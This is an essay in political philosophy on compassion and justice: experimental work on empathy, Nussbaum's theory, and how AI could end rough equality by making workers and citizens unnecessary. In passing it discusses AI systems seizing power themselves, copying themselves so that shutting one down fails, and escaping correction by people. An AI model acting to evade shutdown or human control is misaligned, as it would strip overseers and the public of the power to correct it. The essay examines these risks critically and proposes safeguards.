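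Batson ran many later experiments, often asking some students to imagine a person's feelings and others to focus on technical details of the broadcast about her. Nussbaum thinks he shows convincingly that compassion leads to unselfish help. She also points out that the people in need were usually much like his participants. For example, when he wanted someone very different from students at the University of Kansas, he chose a student from Kansas State. She adds that he relied heavily on students' own reports of their emotions.

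These results are only moderately encouraging for Anna. A rich man can avoid her by never visiting a care home, and he may think of her as quite unlike himself. In Batson's experiment, four out of five students who could leave and thought Elaine was unlike them left her to receive the shocks.

Asking him to imagine her life might not help much either. In a 2020 meta-analysis of many experiments, William McAuliffe and colleagues found that people felt less concern when told to stay objective, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably produce more concern than giving no instructions. If this also holds outside the laboratory, governments may do more good by not teaching people to stay detached than by urging them to feel more concern.

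### One child or three million

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, asked whether people care more about one person than about many people. They paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, saw her picture, and gave $2.83 on average. Others read statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi, and gave $1.17 on average.

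The researchers had first told half the participants that people tend to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This made donations more equal, but only by reducing what people gave to Rokia. Participants who had been told this gave $1.36 to her and $1.26 in response to the statistics. In another experiment, with 159 people, average gifts were $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 when the appeal for Rokia included the statistics.

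A more recent study casts doubt on the basic effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, published by Maier and colleagues in 2024. In the first of the original experiments, whether people read about Rokia or the statistics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in donations. Maier and colleagues estimated the effect at zero, with a margin of error extending only to 0.3 per cent.

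*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans. It found no difference in people's willingness to help one identified person and one unidentified person, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had found an average correlation of only 0.05. The effect may exist in some circumstances, but it is probably much smaller than the original donations suggest.

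This weakens both the case for relying on a single sad face to win support for the poor and the complaint that compassion ignores numbers. Small and colleagues thought that careful reflection might make people more generous to groups who arouse little sympathy at first. They cite a study in which people decided who should receive subsidised AIDS drugs. Political liberals who were distracted by another task gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness, but those who could concentrate helped these patients as much as other patients.

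### Does power reduce compassion?

Rousseau's remark about kings suggests that powerful people feel less compassion for others. In 2008 Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of students tell each other about something that had caused them great suffering. Students who generally felt more powerful reported less compassion for their partners. But unsympathetic people might be more inclined to feel powerful, so the study does not show that power was the cause.

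In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues tried to create a feeling of power by asking some students to recall having power over someone. Others recalled someone having power over them. All of them then drew an E on their own foreheads. A third of the students who recalled having power drew it so it looked backwards to other people, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less attentive to how others see things. But when psychologists in the Many Labs 3 project repeated another experiment from the same paper with roughly 3,000 people, they found no effect.

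Research on wealth is also inconsistent. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2010 that people of lower social class were more generous to strangers, but in 2015 Martin Korndörfer and colleagues found the opposite tendency in large surveys from several countries.

There is therefore little reliable evidence that power by itself destroys compassion. But recalling a time when one was in charge is very different from ruling people who can never resist, and no experimenter could ethically create that situation. History is a better guide, and Hume's example of Europeans in America suggests that such power may destroy compassion.

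### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out attractive or familiar people and leaves everyone else in the dark. Politicians can also use empathy to start wars by telling vivid stories about the enemy's victims.

Some of his best evidence comes from a 1995 experiment by Batson, in which students heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of the students told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had first imagined how she felt. Moving her up was unfair to the other children, whose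 stories the students had not heard.

Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion. Nussbaum also distinguishes compassion from empathy, so they disagree less than his title suggests. But compassion as she describes it can be as selective as empathy, because it depends on who matters to us. Her example is a baseball game in Chicago soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The crowd honoured dead firefighters and cheered the visiting team from New York. After a few beers, some of the same crowd chanted "U-S-A" at an umpire who had ruled against Chicago.

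Nussbaum's reply is to build the lessons of compassion into law, so that the help people receive does not depend on who has moved us today. Compassion for Sheri might persuade voters to pay for more treatment, while a published rule would decide which child receives it next. In *Compassion & terror*, she calls this general approach "compassion within the limits of respect".

Nussbaum gives three reasons for not relying on respect for human dignity without compassion. First, she argues that philosophers have often explained dignity by contrasting people with animals, which leaves animals out. Second, the Stoics held that misfortune cannot damage dignity. Seneca told masters not to beat or rape their slaves, but he did not condemn slavery, because he thought a slave's mind was still free. Third, she doubts that impartial respect moves people strongly enough. The emperor Marcus Aurelius tried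 to care equally about everyone by caring less about anyone in particular, and he practised thinking of sex as the rubbing of membranes. Nussbaum finds the resulting life close to death.

But Marcus is an extreme case. A tax inspector can treat every taxpayer alike and still adore her own children. Her impartiality at work only requires her to follow the rules, even when she feels differently about different people.

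### Founding institutions and keeping them going

Compassion can help found institutions. Nussbaum says the British movement for the humane treatment of animals relied heavily on stories such as *Black Beauty*, a novel narrated by a horse. Anna Sewell published it in 1877, too late to have inspired the law against cruelty to cattle that Parliament passed in 1822, but it gave many more readers a reason to want such laws and to see them obeyed.

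Compassion cannot settle what an institution should do, such as how much Anna should receive from a legislature or whether it should help her before someone else. Nussbaum says that we need a separate theory of whom to care about, which misfortunes matter and who is to blame for them. A capability threshold could answer some of these questions. Compassion also cannot keep an institution running from day to day, because Anna needs breakfast every morning, whether or not anybody feels sorry for her.

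Compassion is still necessary when people want to abolish the institution. Suppose A votes for a tax to support C while he values C's units at half his own. If he later values them at only a third, the law still makes him pay, as Nussbaum wants, but he would now vote to repeal it. C is then safe only if enough other people still care, or if A cannot change the law by himself. In a country of rough equals, A needs other people's votes and obedience, so they can hold him to what he agreed to when he was more generous. If he needed neither, C's support would depend on how A felt at the time.

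## Whether AI could end rough equality among people

Rulers and employers in a country of rough equals need other people to grow food, pay taxes and carry out orders, and those people can cause trouble by refusing. AI could weaken this dependence in two ways. A person, firm or government might use AI systems to do work, or apply force, that used to require many people's cooperation, and could then dominate people who had no similar systems. Or AI systems might come to act for themselves, so that human beings had to reach terms with them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly distinguishes people using AI to seize power from AI systems seizing it themselves. In the second case, human beings could remain roughly equal to one another but all be too weak to resist the AI systems.

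### Why governments and employers have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people to run. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote and shop, but also by being necessary to them. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, so most businesses have needed workers to make their goods and workers' wages to buy them.

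Governments have needed people too. They tax earnings, so they gain when citizens are healthy and educated. They rely on soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may let a hated government fall. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance on citizens did much to make states more responsive to them.

AI might remove each of these needs. A government could tax the profits of a few AI companies, guard itself with autonomous weapons, and use surveillance to find the organisers of a protest before it starts. It could then lose its citizens' support without losing much money or force. The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison is imperfect, because oil states still need human soldiers, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its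 oil.

Nobody has to plan this change. A firm may replace its staff because its rivals have done so, and a government may automate its army because it fears its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues describe one outcome in which people grow richer but lose influence, and a worse one in which they can no longer afford necessities. A government could prevent the worse outcome by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

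### The bargain with machines

In the earlier example, A and B could each make 10 units alone or 30 together, and they left out C, who added little and could do no harm. Suppose A now owns machines that make 40 units without anyone's help and keep him safe from attack. B would add 1 unit and needs 5 to live. Including B would raise the total to 41 but leave A with only 36, so A leaves B out. B is now excluded for the same reasons as C, although he is as strong and skilled as before.

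When A and B shared 30 units evenly, A would lose 5 units if B refused to cooperate. Now A gains 4 units if B stays away. B could still give A a reason to include him by threatening to destroy more than 4 units, but the machines prevent him from destroying any. Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest, alone or with allies, no longer applies to A.

Safety from B allows A to dominate him, while the machines' output determines whether A has any use for him. If the machines made 40 units but could not protect A, B could force his way into the agreement by threatening to destroy 5 units. If they protected A but produced nothing, A would still need B's labour. He could make B work, feed him 5 units and keep 25 of the 30 the two of them produced, instead of the 15 he had when they were equals.

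B used to make 10 units alone, and perhaps he still could. Millions of people like B could also trade with one another and ignore A, as long as they kept their land and tools. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and an AI owner who was safe from attack could take these resources. B's independence would then depend on property rights that A had no selfish reason to respect.

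The example also has only one owner of machines. If there were two, and neither could defeat the other, they would still have reason to make peace with each other. Their rivalry would help B only if he could affect its outcome, for instance by voting.

### Unequal access to AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* (2026) that people may differ in whether they can use an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A tenant might have one cheap agent to dispute a bill, while her landlord has hundreds of better ones to pursue every tenant at once.

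Sharp and colleagues think AI agents differ from earlier technology because their owner can delegate whole tasks to them, as if directing a workforce, and one side's agents can negotiate directly against the other's. Rich people have always been able to hire human helpers, but those helpers can resign or refuse an order. An owner of a thousand obedient agents would have much less reason to worry about either.

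AI agents could also narrow the gap, for example by helping poor people claim benefits they are entitled to. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) think agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the rich get from lawyers and personal assistants. But online platforms often block agents, and Pattison and colleagues want the law to limit such blocking.

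Both papers mainly offer arguments. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups of agents did better on hard tasks, and others in which adding similar agents helped little, but they do not measure how much power anyone has gained. Having his own agent would also do little for B if A did not need him as a worker or customer. The agent could get B a better price from a shop that wanted to sell to him, but it could not make A want to deal with him.

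### AI systems as parties

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could be a person on Rawls's account. They also consider how such machines would disrupt his circumstances of justice. An AI system could split into many copies, merge them again, restore itself from an earlier version and last indefinitely. People could not threaten it with bodily harm, though they might destroy it in other ways. Rawls's assumption that others could unite to block anyone's plans might then fail. People can unite against a human tyrant, who has to sleep and can be in only one place, but if they shut down one copy of a machine, thousands more might still be running.

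Artificial persons would need electricity and computing power instead of food and shelter. These still come from resources that humans use, so the two groups might have to share. But artificial persons might not need human cooperation to get them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city, and ask whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

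Copying also makes it hard to count citizens. If an AI system made a million copies of itself the night before an election, "one person, one vote" would not settle how many votes it should have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that artificial persons would have claims of justice, but that existing principles could not apply to them unchanged. They leave open whether humans and machines should share a constitution or live as separate peoples.

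Their argument concerns machines that do not yet exist, and they leave open whether such machines would be roughly equal to human beings. An AI system that depended on data centres under human control would have a serious weakness. But a system could acquire bargaining power without Rawls's two moral powers, since it would only have to be able to harm people or withhold something they needed.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could accept the authority of a system far more intelligent than they are, even over a limited range of decisions. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. A legislature that gives a central bank control of interest rates can understand the bank's reasons, judge its record and take the power back.

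Rost tests the imagined authority on six conditions:

1. It has a legitimate claim to govern.
2. It answers for its decisions.
3. People can correct it or shut it down.
4. People can contest its decisions effectively, so that it does not dominate them.
5. It keeps to the matters that require it.
6. The arrangement holds up under stress.

He finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might address two of them by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. He thinks the other two need new theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons or effectively contest the decisions of a permanently superior mind. The checks would also tend to fail together, since each requires people to understand what the system is doing.

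Rost assumes a vast difference in ability and works out what would follow, but doesn't measure how large the difference is now. People might use other AI systems to check the one in authority, but they would then have to know whether to trust those systems.

### Objections to the disempowerment argument

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him. Societies rarely unite this way, except against serious criminals, and the post predicts that AI systems in China and America will not unite against humanity either. It also predicts that many people will own AI, with plenty of checks and balances.

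This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that all AI systems will act together, but it works less well when the concern is a single actor equipped with AI. A dictator who wants to rob one man today needs police, clerks and judges to cooperate, and each may hesitate. If machines did all those jobs, he would not need to persuade anybody. Widespread ownership of AI would then protect people only if their own systems were strong enough to stop his.

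In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He says the feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. A major conflict might begin before powerful AI arrives, because people expect it.

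Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not coordinate to stop the process because companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that this does not make defeat inevitable. Workers and voters have most power to resist while others still need them, so their chances depend heavily on when they act.

Another critical post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, since people who lost their wages might still live on, for example, shares in AI companies. Widespread, secure ownership would help a great deal. But people who lived entirely on dividends would depend on the authorities to enforce their claim to them, and they couldn't earn back what they lost as a worker can.

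### How far employers still need workers

In late 2026 employers still depend heavily on human labour. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* reports the bank's unofficial count of US corporate job cuts that it attributes to AI, from May 2023 to October 2026. The total is small in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. In an OECD survey that People Matters also cites, employers using AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting them. Eleven per cent had reduced their workforce in the previous year, and only a fraction of those gave AI as a major reason.

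Young workers seem to have fared worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that researchers at the same Stanford laboratory still saw no mass displacement in 2026 and linked the gap for young workers mainly to reduced hiring.

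More recent French figures suggest that the slowdown may have reached experienced workers. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study of job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. By the third quarter of 2026, growth in vacancies since the launch of ChatGPT was 12.4 per cent lower for each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI, compared with less exposed jobs in the same sector. The gap was similar for jobs requiring more than four years' experience. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

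Wages are a more direct sign of bargaining power than jobs, because people may accept worse pay to stay employed. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was larger for the lowest-paid quarter and not significant for top earners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes mainly in employment, not pay. Edlich and Slok work for an investment firm, and their result needs independent confirmation.

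Goldman also found that people who lost jobs highly exposed to AI from 2025 onwards took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers. The survey data did not record whether AI had caused a layoff, so the bank inferred it from people's occupations and industries. If the finding is right, workers in these jobs have less power to refuse bad terms, because they would take longer to find work if they lost their jobs.

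Evidence from before companies began to use today's AI agents is more encouraging. RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026) links greater exposure to AI with faster employment growth between 2005 and 2023. Employers also still need people to supervise AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) concludes that software written by AI depends heavily on human judgment, checking and maintenance, and warns that companies that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experts.

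None of these studies shows that employers can do without most workers. But they do not refute the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns what happens once machines can do nearly everything. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion, so high wages today would be compatible with a later fall.

Employment studies also cannot show how much governments depend on consent. Governments still tax ordinary people's earnings and employ human soldiers, police and judges. A government could still need its citizens' cooperation when unemployment is high, or no longer fear a revolt even when jobs are plentiful.

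### What would show that rough equality had ended

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of national output and counting AI's share separately. They would also track how many major company decisions AI systems make, the role of these systems in the security forces, and whether voting still affects what governments do. A fall in labour's share would be a warning, but not proof, that people were losing power. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians avoid angering them because they vote.

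A more direct test is what happens when people refuse to cooperate. Rough equality would have ended if an AI-equipped actor could keep producing through a general strike, pay its costs without ordinary taxpayers, enforce its orders without people who might disobey, and defeat everyone else even if they joined forces. A company that could replace its whole staff but still feared the courts would not meet this test, nor would a government whose robot army depended on foreign suppliers for parts.

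To judge whether AI systems themselves could dominate them, people need to know whether they could take back the work they have handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether delegation remains reversible in practice, since a formal right to withdraw it may be worth little. A hospital, for example, may be free to switch off the system that schedules its operations but have no staff left who can do the job. It could check this by running without the system for a day. That test would not detect domination by whoever owns the AI systems, because the owner might be able to switch them off when nobody else could.

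People's comfort is not good evidence in either case. Bales notes that one party can have power over another without using it. Suppose A gave B 20 units a year out of kindness. B would live better than when he was A's equal and had 15, but he would have no means of objecting if A stopped.

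## What each theory owes people whom AI has left without power

If A feeds B only out of kindness, B may still have a claim that A should not stop. Whether he does depends on where claims of justice come from, and a larger case shows how much the theories differ on this.

Suppose Anna lives in a country with ten million residents. Its government and three firms own AI systems that produce 1,000 units of goods a year, provide all the government's revenue, and do the work of police, soldiers and most officials. About a thousand ministers and executives control these systems, along with most of the land and energy. The other residents could live decently on 50 units between them, but they have nothing the controllers need and cannot seriously damage the machines. One of them is Lena, who kept a bus company's accounts until the company replaced her.

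Kulveit and colleagues describe a government much like this one, which no longer relies on its citizens for taxes, security or the working of the law. Risse (2019) gave an earlier version of this idea in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, imagining rich people who withdraw to gated communities where machines grow the food. He points out that landowners once needed tenants and factory owners needed workers and customers, but people who own data and algorithms may need none of them.

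Hume, Rawls, Nagel, Kittay and Nussbaum developed their theories for other cases, so the conclusions here about Lena's country are inferences from those theories, except where a named author writes about AI.

### Mutual advantage

Under a theory of mutual advantage, Lena has no claim, because the controllers can keep 1,000 units if they ignore the residents but only 950 if they support them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a formal model to work out how much leverage people would need. He mostly treats AI systems as the other party, but says that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. In his model, people's leverage comes from what they contribute and the damage they can do. Suppose that some years ago the residents' work added 20 of the 1,000 units, and that they could have destroyed another 40. A breakdown in relations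 would have left the controllers with 940 units, so they did better to give the residents 50 and keep 950. Now the machines do all the work and guards limit the damage to 10 units. A breakdown would leave the controllers with 990, so they will give the residents no more than 10.

Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, and for the residents this may be less than they had before AI existed. So everyone could accept a peaceful agreement that left Lena worse off than when she kept accounts.

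Mohseni argues that economic growth gives an owner who does not care about people no reason to keep them, even if it soon makes the controllers so rich that they hardly notice 50 units. He agrees that growth makes people cheap to keep, but he points to American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. However, his model assumes, but does not show, that people will lose their leverage as AI improves.

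A few residents might keep some bargaining power. Suppose 200 engineers are the only people who can repair the factory that makes the computer chips. Mohseni argues that people have leverage only if they supply something the other side cannot get elsewhere, so the engineers could demand good terms. They could demand them for everyone or only for themselves, and under mutual advantage they have no reason to include Lena.

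Hume would at least want the controllers to treat Lena gently. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) notes that he listed moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice in the *Treatise*, and added rough equality only in the *Enquiry*. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, argues against Barry and Nussbaum that Hume did not build mutual advantage into these conditions. Even if Hope is right, Lena would be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures. She still has the deeds to her flat, but justice would no longer require the controllers to respect them.

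### Rawls on either reading

Lena has both of Rawls's moral powers, and as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar emphasise, he came to regard these as sufficient for full and equal membership of society. But his circumstances of justice still create a problem. If they determine whom justice covers, it excludes her because she is too weak, whatever her moral powers. If they determine when a society needs rules of justice, the result is hardly better, because a thousand people can now dominate everyone else and the conditions Rawls lists no longer hold in her country.

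Rawls's natural duties can protect people whom AI has left without power, because they include a duty to uphold just institutions that already exist. If the country had reasonably just institutions before AI made its residents unnecessary, the controllers would do wrong by dismantling those institutions. The argument is weaker in a country that never had such institutions, because Rawls asks people to help create them only when this does not burden them too much.

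Risse thinks people can demand social justice because they cooperate in a complex economy and comply with its rules. He concludes that those outside the economy would no longer have "any political or philosophical grounds" for the demand. They would still have claims based on common humanity, but he expects these to motivate hardly anyone.

This concedes too much to the controllers. Lena still obeys the law, and she would work if anyone wanted her to. On Lister's version of reciprocity, only a refusal to contribute would weaken her claim. Her low output also results from how the country has organised its economy, just as the deaf clerk's did in an office that relied on the telephone. If reorganising the economy could cancel her claims, a government could answer any complaint about economic injustice by ensuring that the economy no longer needed the people who complained.

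If Rawls's principles do cover Lena, they demand a great deal. The difference principle can justify high pay that encourages people to train and work, but a machine's output does not depend on how rich its owner is. The thousand controllers might need some reward for investing, but that could hardly justify their keeping 950 units. Rawls also wants citizens who are equally able and motivated to have roughly equal influence on politics, regardless of wealth. Redistributing income would not achieve this while the controllers still commanded the army.

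The controllers would comply only if they had a sense of justice. Today's controllers may have acquired one as Rawls describes, by growing up under institutions that benefited them, but their children might grow up relying on machines and owing very little to strangers.

### Nagel and the ruler who stops claiming authority

Under Nagel's theory, Lena has a claim to a fair share even though the state has no use for her, because the claim comes from the state's authority over her. The government still makes laws for her, punishes her if she breaks them and says that it acts on her behalf. It therefore has to justify a system that leaves ten million people with 50 units or less.

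The government could announce that it no longer claims any authority and will simply use force, like the king who gave up his claim to rule the south. Nagel's best answer was that such a king must either govern his subjects lawfully or let them form their own state. Kings have seldom wanted to rule by force alone because they cannot afford a soldier for every taxpayer, so they need most people to believe they have a duty to obey. AI systems that could watch and restrain everybody would make ruling by force much cheaper, and the king's announcement, now mainly a philosopher's puzzle, would become a practical option. Lena would keep her human rights and her claim to live under some lawful government, but she would have no direct complaint about her share until she had such a government.

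The controllers could also move to an enclave with their machines and grant the rest of the country independence. Lena would then have only a humanitarian claim against her former rulers, as people in Sierra Leone had against Britain after independence.

Nagel could object to the terms of the separation. While the residents and controllers share a state, the residents can demand a fair division of its land, energy and machinery, and the controllers cannot cancel that demand by leaving with everything. This seems right, but the residents' future would then depend on a settlement they have no power to enforce.

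If the three firms had armed machines of their own and could refuse to pay tax, the country would no longer have an effective sovereign. On Nagel's theory, the firms' owners might then not owe Lena a fair share.

### Care for people who could look after themselves

On Goodin's principle, the controllers' duties grow with their power. Lena is vulnerable to their decisions in almost every part of her life, and nobody else can help her.

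Kittay distinguishes inevitable dependency from dependency that social arrangements create, and this distinction affects what the controllers should do. Anna would need care in any society, but Lena depends on the controllers only because they hold the land and the machines. A monthly payment would keep Lena alive without giving her back the means to support herself. An ethics of care therefore seems to require the controllers to return enough land, energy and equipment for residents to produce things for one another, and to keep paying for the care of people like Anna.

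Kittay also insists that care must suit the person who receives it. Unlike Anna, Lena can say when it does not, but the controllers can ignore her. They are also unlikely to feel responsible for someone they never see. A minister who employs a nurse for his mother learns something about the nurse's life. If a machine looks after his mother, he may never meet anyone who lives on the payments he controls.

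### A comfortable income without political rights

In outline, Nussbaum's theory requires the government to bring everyone up to the capability thresholds. Doing so would take 50 of 1,000 units, so the government has enough resources, and the residents' claims never depended on their being useful to it.

Now suppose the controllers generously give the residents 200 units, four times what a decent life requires, but take away their right to vote. Lena might live better than she did on her salary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for sharing income, including in an economy where AI does all essential tasks, so such payments are not far-fetched.

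Nussbaum would still call the arrangement unjust, because neither money nor comfort can make up for a missing political right. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, quote a 1997 essay in which she wrote that a society that overrides political liberties gives its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction". The phrase is hard to reconcile with her later work on animals, in which she argues that they too need more than satisfaction.

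The income would also be insecure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state, which gains economic leverage over the people it pays.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes the related argument that superintelligent machines would dominate people even if they treated them kindly. He writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does so. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow explains his argument using the example of a benevolent dictator, and it applies at least as well to human rulers as to AI.

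He also cites Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. If Lena hesitates to criticise a minister because he might cut her payments, she fails the test however large the payments are.

### A vote that can change nothing

Suppose the controllers then give everyone the vote again. Nine million residents support a party that promises to break up the three firms. The party wins every seat in parliament and passes a law to do so, but the systems that run the courts and the police do not enforce it.

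Kulveit and colleagues expect a milder version of this, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI systems to write laws and tell them what the law is. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that great inequalities of power can exist even with free and fair elections, and that democratic states already do little to hold the wealthy to account. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes the more confident view that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Lena and her neighbours can still vote and elect representatives, but they have lost the power to regulate AI.

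Nussbaum would not consider their vote enough, because she wants people to be able to take an effective part in politics. Lena knows how to vote and is allowed to, but the conditions that would make her vote matter are missing.

One vote rarely decides even an ordinary election, so Nussbaum cannot require that Lena's vote alone make a difference. A more sensible requirement is that the residents could change something important by voting together. This goes beyond Nussbaum's wording, but it gives her idea of effective participation a definite meaning. One test could be whether the machines that collect taxes and command the police would obey a newly elected government if the old one ordered them not to.

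### Allies, speech and a state of one's own

Under every theory here except mutual advantage, the controllers owe Lena something, but each of these theories depends on the controllers' conscience to make them provide it. The past treatment of disabled people, animals and foreigners is an imperfect guide to whether the controllers would.

Disabled people won rights partly because they had powerful allies, including a union, judges and senators. In Lena's country, nearly everyone who might help her has lost power too. Residents could still occupy a ministry, and the minister might be ashamed to use force against them on camera. But he would not have to worry that the guards might refuse his orders, and he could control what the public saw.

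People without power might still have allies among the controllers. A minister who loses his job joins the residents, and his children may join them too, so he has a selfish reason to protect them. As with insurance against disability, that reason lasts only while he thinks he could lose his power. The controllers might also agree to look after only one another's families. Foreign governments could put pressure on the country if they needed their own citizens enough to care what those citizens thought.

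The comparison with animals is too pessimistic in other ways. Residents can speak, reason and organise, so a trustee doesn't have to guess what they want from how hard they push against a door. They also already hold property, contracts and citizenship. Lawmakers could ignore hens by doing nothing, but the controllers would have to break promises and take things away from residents. That may be harder for controllers who grew up believing in the law. Residents could also rally around a definite event, such as the day the courts stop hearing their cases. But these advantages depend on somebody having to respond. If nobody has to, Lena can describe her situation far better than a horse could, but she is no more able to change it.

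Foreigners usually have a government of their own. The government of Sierra Leone is weak, but it needs its citizens' support, and it can open schools or bargain with other countries on the girl's behalf. Lena's own government no longer needs her. She might try to emigrate, but a country with similar machines would not need her either. On Nagel's theory, however, Lena, unlike the girl, can demand a fair share from the controllers for as long as they govern her.

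### Guaranteed access to AI agents

If AI took away the residents' bargaining power, giving them AI of their own might restore some of it. Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, which treats access to AI agents as one of Rawls's primary goods because an agent is useful for almost any plan of life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to make a real difference, even if other people had better ones or more of them. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether a government should provide the agents or subsidise private ones.

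*Embodied AI* (2025), a paper mainly about robots, mentions a similar proposal for universal basic compute, which would guarantee people access to AI systems. It describes such proposals as "very sparse and abstract". Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions.

Lena's agent could read a 4,000-page budget, discover that ministers had cut payments to her district, and put her in touch with 50,000 other people who had lost money. But an agent is a resource, and Nussbaum's objection to measuring resources applies to it. Ratti and Graves give the example of a bicycle. It greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but not in a desert. Similarly, an agent that wrote excellent complaints would be of little use if no office had to answer them.

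The more serious objection is that the controllers own the data centres, so they could switch off Lena's agent on the day she organised a protest, or have it report on her. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in, and that those with the fewest alternatives would depend on their agents most.

Even an agent that nobody tampered with might be outmatched, because an agent's value in a lawsuit or negotiation depends partly on what the other side has. If the controllers can set a thousand better agents against Lena's, a fixed minimum will soon be inadequate, and she may need something closer to equality, as she does with the vote. The entitlement would be much safer if residents owned some data centres and the power stations that supplied them. But people who could hold on to those would not be powerless, so residents would have to acquire them before losing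 their bargaining power.

### Representation and independent monitoring

As another remedy, a country could adapt the UN disability convention's rules on consultation and independent monitoring. The controllers would have to consult an elected residents' council before changing how AI systems shared out income or used force. Independent inspectors could examine the systems' records, and residents could complain to an international committee. Lena could make better use of the council than Anna, because Lena can choose a representative and vote him out.

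Inspectors who discover an abuse cannot stop it themselves. Those who monitor the convention can appeal to voters, courts and other governments, and a government that needs any of these has some reason to listen. The controllers may need other governments, but they don't need voters or courts. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that oversight boards could stay in place but be unable to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

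Monitoring would therefore do more good before the residents lost their power than afterwards. Mohseni recommends tracking how far AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. For example, if inspectors reported that the government would be able to run the electricity grid without staff in two years, electricians would know that a strike would still work until then.

### Entrenching rights while people still have bargaining power

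People could use the time they have to write down what the controllers will owe them later. Mohseni gives a reason to do this early. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will soon be able to break them, and any later agreement would reflect its greater strength. He concludes that a device for binding the stronger party is most likely to work if people build it while they still have leverage.

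Others propose specific measures. *Position* (2026) argues that legislators should tax the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Risse would strengthen social and global justice now, partly because fairer societies would keep people involved in a shared economy. A constitution could go further, for example by guaranteeing residents a share of everything AI produces, so that their income grew with output, and by forbidding automated police to act against them without an order from a human court.

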